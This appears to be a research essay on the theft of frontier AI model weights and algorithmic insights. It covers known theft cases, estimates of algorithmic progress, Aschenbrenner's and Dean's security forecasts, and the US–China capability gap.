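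OpenAI had begun to respond by 2024, when it created a safety and security committee that included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. The law limits such a response by barring OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality.

Distillation calls for different defences. Developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, and many hide their models' step-by-step reasoning so that rivals cannot train on it. According to CNAS, some users still trick the models into revealing it. Toner warned that stricter monitoring would also block more legitimate customers. A developer may also see little of how customers use its model through another company's cloud. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's outputs with the developer.

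### Thefts that stay out of the public record

The public cases are not a representative sample of thefts. Outsiders learned about the OpenAI intrusion more than a year later, only because two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper. Companies often have little reason to announce that someone has stolen their research, and a successful intelligence service will not announce it either. Leading states run OC4 operations routinely, but the thefts from Google, OpenAI and xAI involved two employees and a hacker whom OpenAI took for a private individual. These cases offer some evidence about insiders and opportunists, but almost none about how well model weights or algorithmic insights would withstand a determined state.

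The cases also over-represent people who copied files, as Ding and Li allegedly did, because copying can leave digital traces that an employer can find. Participants in RAND's 2026 study were especially worried about leaks through conversation, such as an employee explaining a method over dinner. These leave no digital traces, so the shortage of court cases is not evidence that the participants were wrong. Stolen weights can also go unnoticed if the thief runs the model privately. For both assets, a lack of known thefts may mean that the defences work or that thefts have gone undetected.

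A company that sees its own method in a competitor's product may not know whether the competitor stole it, hired someone who understood it, worked it out from the finished model or discovered it independently. If a training trick leaves no visible sign, the original developer might never notice the copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give their inventor an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. The number of known thefts therefore doesn't show how often insights leak or how much of a rival's progress comes from them.

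## Estimates of what each asset is worth to an adversary

None of the known thefts of AI know-how led to a known product, so estimates of its value have to be based on what a thief could do with it and on how fast AI methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues start with what a thief could do. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run or adapt the model immediately, without doing any research, while someone who steals an insight still has to build a model but can use the insight in every model they build afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. A thief who got this method before its inventors published it could have improved each new generation of models.

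An insight gives a thief that lasting advantage only if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Its value can therefore range from almost nothing to more than that of any single model.

### A criminal group and a state-backed laboratory

A criminal group with a handful of rented chips gains far more from weights, because even an older model is useful to it. The group cannot afford to train a frontier model, so a recipe for doing so is of little direct use, though it could sell the recipe to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for fine-tuning methods, prompting techniques and the software that lets a model carry out long tasks, which are all cheap to apply. Even a small group could use a stolen method of this kind to get more out of a model whose weights are public.

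A state-backed laboratory with a large cluster already trains its own models, so stolen weights mainly save it the months it would need to catch up, and its own next model may surpass them. A stolen insight makes its whole cluster more productive. A method that halves the compute needed for training is equivalent to an extra 100,000 chips for a laboratory that has 100,000, but only eight more for a group that has eight.

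The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much good methods can help a laboratory that is short of chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million, an investment few thieves could match.

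### How quickly better methods replace computing power

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic advance by the compute it saves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on standard tests of predicting text. They began with an established formula for a model's error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the data. The error falls as N and D grow. The team then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as adding weights and training text, and that this effect grows by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two effects together give the growth in effective compute.

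On this estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 in a year (2 to the power of 1.5). A rival that is a year behind and steals the leading laboratory's methods therefore gains as much as if it had made its cluster about 2.8 times as large.

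The same trend makes stolen weights cheaper to replace. After 16 months, or two halvings, a laboratory with up-to-date methods can train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute. At constant prices, a training run that cost $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, would then cost less than $20 million. Within the confidence interval, a year's lead could be worth 1.8 to 5.3 times the compute, and the share needed after 16 months could be between a ninth and almost a half.

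In a race, stolen weights lose value even faster, because the leaders also buy more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about 15-fold a year, so a year-old stolen model would have been trained with about a fifteenth of the newest model's effective compute.

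### Why the trend does not price a single insight

The eight-month figure averages many advances of very different sizes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress, though the confidence interval runs from 3 to 46. They warn that their method cannot measure other specific innovations or progress over short periods. The figure also leaves out everything developers do to a model after its main training, including the human-feedback method in RAND's example.

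Much of the progress behind the trend was also public, and a thief gains only from what it does not already know. If a rival could learn half of a year's progress from published papers, measured in halvings of the compute required, the secret half would be worth about 1.7 times the compute rather than 2.8 times.

Later research has not settled the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty is about how much capability improves with extra compute, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models.

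In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, giving the most weight to the falling cost of running models, and got about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) added up the contributions of individual innovations and got 2.1-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Compute needed after 16 months |
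|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training at the largest scales, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Not given as a range | 37% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training, for a given capability score | 6× | 1–50× | 9% |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 29% |

Three of the four central estimates lie between 2 and 3, but they share some data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

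### What scale means for a thief with less compute

Gundlach and colleagues also question whether one rate can apply to everyone. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute training then required. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects overlapped, so together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. A thief who steals several improvements therefore cannot expect to multiply their reported gains.

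Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even with estimates for improvements they did not test. The trend found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain when extended over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the transformer's advantage, which grows with compute. In their experiments, its lead over the design it replaced rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. They calculate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023's large training runs. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, so this last figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude.

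If they are right, a thief with less compute gains less from a stolen insight, because it reduces the compute needed by a smaller factor and is applied to a smaller cluster. Such a thief may also overlook the most valuable ideas in a stolen archive, since an idea that greatly improves large training runs can look unimpressive in a small test. A well-equipped laboratory may also gain less than the historical trend suggests, because that trend compares modern methods with those of 2012, and any serious laboratory already uses transformers.

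The know-how that gives one company an edge over another may be worth more at small scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding, because they measured how much the field's shared ideas help at each scale, while Mertens and colleagues measured how much companies differ after controlling for scale and release date.

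A thief with few chips might therefore gain more from a recipe for efficient small models than from a new architecture. But Mertens and colleagues could not separate the effect of recipes from that of good datasets or skilled engineering, which a stolen document does not supply. They also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so even the company that owns the know-how does not benefit equally from it every time.

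### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated what algorithmic secrets would be worth to a state with plenty of compute. He assumed that better algorithms would make the same compute about 3.2 times as effective each year, with further gains from making models more useful. If American companies could keep several years of these advances to themselves, he argued, their secrets would be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' costs perhaps threefold.

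Aschenbrenner's multiples depend on a long lead. If compute requirements halve every eight months, a tenfold advantage takes 27 months to build up and a hundredfold advantage takes 53. At Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate, a tenfold advantage takes about three years and a hundredfold advantage about six. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, because the leading ones had stopped publishing their advances.

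He also expected developers to run out of training text and need new methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He thought China would be stuck without those methods, however many chips it had. If so, the value of such a method can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect algorithmic insights before weights because the insights would be valuable sooner. Companies were already developing the methods for much stronger future models, whereas he thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China. Weights would matter most once a model could do AI research by itself. A thief with a large cluster could then run copies of the model to find new insights, and the stolen weights would give a lasting advantage as well as an immediate one. He still wanted companies to start on weight security at once, because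 he expected it to take years to build.

In Tadepalli's model of AI research, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of compute yields both grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Under the model, a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute could run only a tenth as many automated researchers, so stolen weights would help a state catch up but would not make the two sides equal. AI companies already report that their models speed up research, so weights are starting to have this kind of value.

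Aschenbrenner argued that strict security would benefit the United States even if it slowed progress by 10 percent and hurt an individual company. As a rough check, the eight-month trend implies that a company's methods would improve 2.55-fold in a year at 90 percent speed, instead of 2.83-fold at full speed. That slowdown would be well worth accepting if security stopped a rival from copying the year's progress. At half speed, which Brundage thought no company could accept, the improvement would be only 1.7-fold. The calculation assumes that the security works and that the rival cannot discover the same methods independently.

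### The forecast of leaks and the gap in late 2026

In the same essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China "in the next 12-24 months", a period that ended in June 2026. One obvious way to look for the effects is to examine the gap between Chinese and American models.

The gap was already short at the end of 2024. That December, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave DeepSeek's V3 a combined benchmark score of 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Epoch AI once estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months, and it put the lag at four months for the period from January 2026. Epoch AI's figures do not compare countries, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

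The estimated lag depends on the test as well as the date. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Direct comparisons of the two countries also disagree. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as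 nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A small percentage gap is compatible with a delay of many months, especially on tests where all the leading models score well. These comparisons also cover only released models, so they miss any lead a company has in models it hasn't released.

Aschenbrenner expected well-kept secrets to give American developers a lead of several years over Chinese ones, but that lead has not appeared. He predicted this outcome if the secrets leaked. The gap would also stay small if Chinese developers distilled American models, learned from published research or made the same discoveries themselves, so its size alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

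Reasoning models illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a competitor stole an insight or reached it without spying. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and OpenAI used it to train its first reasoning model, introduced in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and a description of its training. A spy could have helped, but RAND counts the general idea of reasoning models among the insights that competitors can easily notice from outside. None of the public theft cases shows China obtaining a decisive breakthrough, so the forecast that it would do so remains unconfirmed. The forecast is also hard to refute, because successful espionage stays secret.

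The gap is a better guide to what Chinese laboratories still stand to gain. If their methods trail by three to nine months, as their models seem to, the missing secrets are worth as much as multiplying their compute by about 1.3 to 2.2, at the eight-month rate. This is far below Aschenbrenner's tenfold, but it excludes any secrets they may already have.

### Separate forecasts for weights and secrets

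*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicts how secure both assets will be at different dates. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within a few years. It gave weights and secrets separate five-level scales more than a year before RAND did. The scales use RAND's classes of attacker but apply stricter tests. At each weight level, a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking its weights within two months. At each secrets level, it has the same chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes of research information from the past month.

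Like RAND, Dean expected secrets to be much harder to protect than weights because they are small and employees can remember them. The forecast compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and calls the difference about a million-fold, though it is two billion-fold. It also assumes that around 1,000 employees had broad access to a leading company's insights. Dean thought someone might be able to steal something important by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

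| Year | Weights at the leading US company | Secrets at the leading US company |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | WSL2 | Even a fairly amateur attack might succeed |
| 2026 | WSL3 | About 2,000 employees have access; an OC3 attack can still succeed |
| 2027 | China steals a leading model early in the year; WSL4 follows, then WSL5 around the end of the year | The company cuts access to 200 people, then to about 100 |
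| 2028 | WSL5 | Top level |

Spies are the main reason progress on secrets is slow. Dean assumed that up to 1 percent of the employees with access would leak to the other side. At that rate, Nevo's formula for leaks gives an 87 percent chance of at least one spy among 200 employees and a 63 percent chance among 100. In Dean's forecast, the last spy loses access when the group is cut to 100 people, which requires either good screening or luck.

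Only part of the forecast can be checked by December 2026. Dean expected China to stay about six months behind until early 2027, which fits the measured gaps. The claim that insiders could easily take secrets fits xAI's allegations against Li. Dean also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but in October China Daily still described a growing group of separate developers catching up with DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether American companies reached WSL3 in 2026, because that depends on internal controls. The predicted theft of a leading model's weights is not due until early 2027.

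Some people in the AI safety debate would set priorities by how much AI speeds up research. On this view, a developer whose models make AI research ten times as fast needs state-proof security for its weights first, and soon afterwards for its secrets and against unauthorized use of the models inside the company. "State-proof" means that even one of China's highest-priority operations would probably fail to steal the weights within two years. This order differs from Aschenbrenner's partly because he put secrets first for the years before AI can automate research, while this view concerns the moment when it can. By then the weights can produce new secrets, and the company has little time to protect one asset before it must protect the other.
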